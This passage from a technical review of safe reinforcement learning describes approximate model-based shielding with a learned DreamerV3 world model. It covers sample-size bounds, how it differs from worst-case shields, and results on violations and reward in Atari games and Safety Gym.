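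The error bound requires the unknown movement to be smooth, with a known limit on its complexity. The data cannot confirm this limit, so the designer has to justify it another way. The noise must also be bounded, because unbounded noise would eventually push the system out of any bounded safe region.

Reed and Lahijanian require every policy that uses only allowed actions to keep its probability of violation below the limit. This is stricter than requiring that some safe continuation exists. They look for the largest set of such policies, but Heck and colleagues proved that in some models this kind of shield cannot allow all safe policies without also allowing unsafe ones.

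### Simulating futures with a learned model

A shield that can simulate runs from the current state does not need a table of states. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) presents this method for agents that see only images. Someone has to label which situations violate the safety requirement, but nobody has to supply a model, because a neural network called DreamerV3 learns to predict how a compressed description of the game changes.

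Whenever the agent proposes an action, the program simulates many short futures that begin with this action and continue with the agent's current policy. If a high enough proportion of them stay safe, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action instead.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of simulated runs. To estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the program needs

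m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating the failure probability to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 1,060 simulated runs, however many states the environment has. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 2.6 million runs. If no run fails, a different calculation requires fewer runs, and 459 safe runs in a row are enough to show with 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.01.

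These numbers assume that the simulation is correct. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli reserve half of the permitted error ε for the model, so the sampling has to be twice as accurate, which takes four times as many runs, or about 4,240. In every state, the differences between the learned and true probabilities of the next states must also add up to at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps. For an error of 0.05 over 30 steps, this limit is about 0.0017.

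In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, the bound requires about 46 million trials of each action to reach this accuracy in a single state with 99 per cent confidence. The condition is also hard to check for a neural network that learns from images.

In their experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli used 512 simulated runs, a risk limit of 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.09. The shield therefore allowed an action if at least 99 per cent of its simulated runs were safe. By their formula for learned models, 512 runs give a confidence of only about 75 per cent, even if the model is accurate enough.

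### The current policy and the safest policy

This method estimates the risk of following the agent's current policy after the proposed action, whereas Q_min is the risk if the agent makes the safest choices after that action. The current policy can't do better than the safest one, so its risk is an upper bound on Q_min over the same horizon. If the estimate is correct and low enough, some safe continuation exists.

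An action can be safe even if its estimated risk is high. Suppose an agent at the original crossing proposes to creep, but its current policy would rush in the next step. The estimated risk is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.099. With a limit of 0.095, the shield rejects creeping, although Q_min is only 0.091. The shield can therefore override an inexperienced agent in situations where careful behaviour would be safe. A designer could instead simulate the backup policy after the proposed action. This would also give an upper bound on Q_min, and a tighter one if the backup policy is good.

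An estimate based on the current policy has the advantage of including risks that the agent would take later. In the three-state model with a limit of 0.2, the risky action in s0 has a Q_min of 0.19, which is below the limit. If the agent would take the risky action again in s1, the simulation gives 0.271, so the shield blocks the action in s0. However, the estimate becomes outdated whenever the policy changes, and small risks can still add up with a moving horizon.

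| Shield | Later choices it assumes | Probabilities it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Galesloot and colleagues | the safest | worst case |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | any that fit the allowance | worst case |
| Brorholt and colleagues | the safest | worst or best case, or a single estimate |
| Reed and Lahijanian | any that the shield allows | worst case |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | the current policy | a learned model without intervals |

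If the shield rejects an action, the agent's safety depends on the backup policy. In the other methods, computing V_min or its robust version also provides a backup policy with a computed risk. Here, a neural network learns the backup policy from experience, and early in training that policy may be no safer than the one it replaces.

### Results in video games and robot simulations

Goodall and Belardinelli trained DreamerV3 on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. They compared the shielded agent with an unshielded one and a third that learned to avoid violations through an adjustable penalty.

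| Game | Violations: no shield | Violations: penalty | Violations: shield | Best score: no shield; shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738; 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24; 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369; 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000; 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860; 145,550 |

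The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21 and 97 per cent, without noticeably lowering the best score. More than 10,000 violations still occurred in each game, so the shield does not guarantee safety. Each result comes from a single training run. In Enduro, two older algorithms without a shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent. In most games, avoiding violations probably also helps the agent to score, which favours the shield.

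Reward and safety conflict more often in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with continuous movements. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) found that the original method learned unreliably on these tasks. They suspect that the agent keeps trying to drive through a dangerous area on the shortest route while the backup policy keeps braking, so the robot makes no progress. They therefore added a penalty for expected violations to the agent's training.

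The following results, averaged over five training runs, compare an agent that had the shield and this penalty with one that had only an adjustable penalty.

| Task | Violations: shield; penalty only | Return: shield; penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 9,354; 24,996 | 17.32; 19.15 |
| Point robot, harder course | 29,720; 52,157 | 10.64; 15.78 |
| Car, easier course | 11,423; 28,639 | 8.87; 11.23 |

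The shielded agents had 43 to 63 per cent fewer violations but earned less reward. On the easier course, Goodall and Belardinelli also trained the point robot for ten times as long. With the simple penalty, the shielded agent's return became unstable and ended at 16.60, compared with 19.74 for the agent without a shield. Learning stayed stable with two penalties that are more elaborate and also reduce the influence of rewards from unsafe behaviour, and the returns ended at 19.45 and 18.66.
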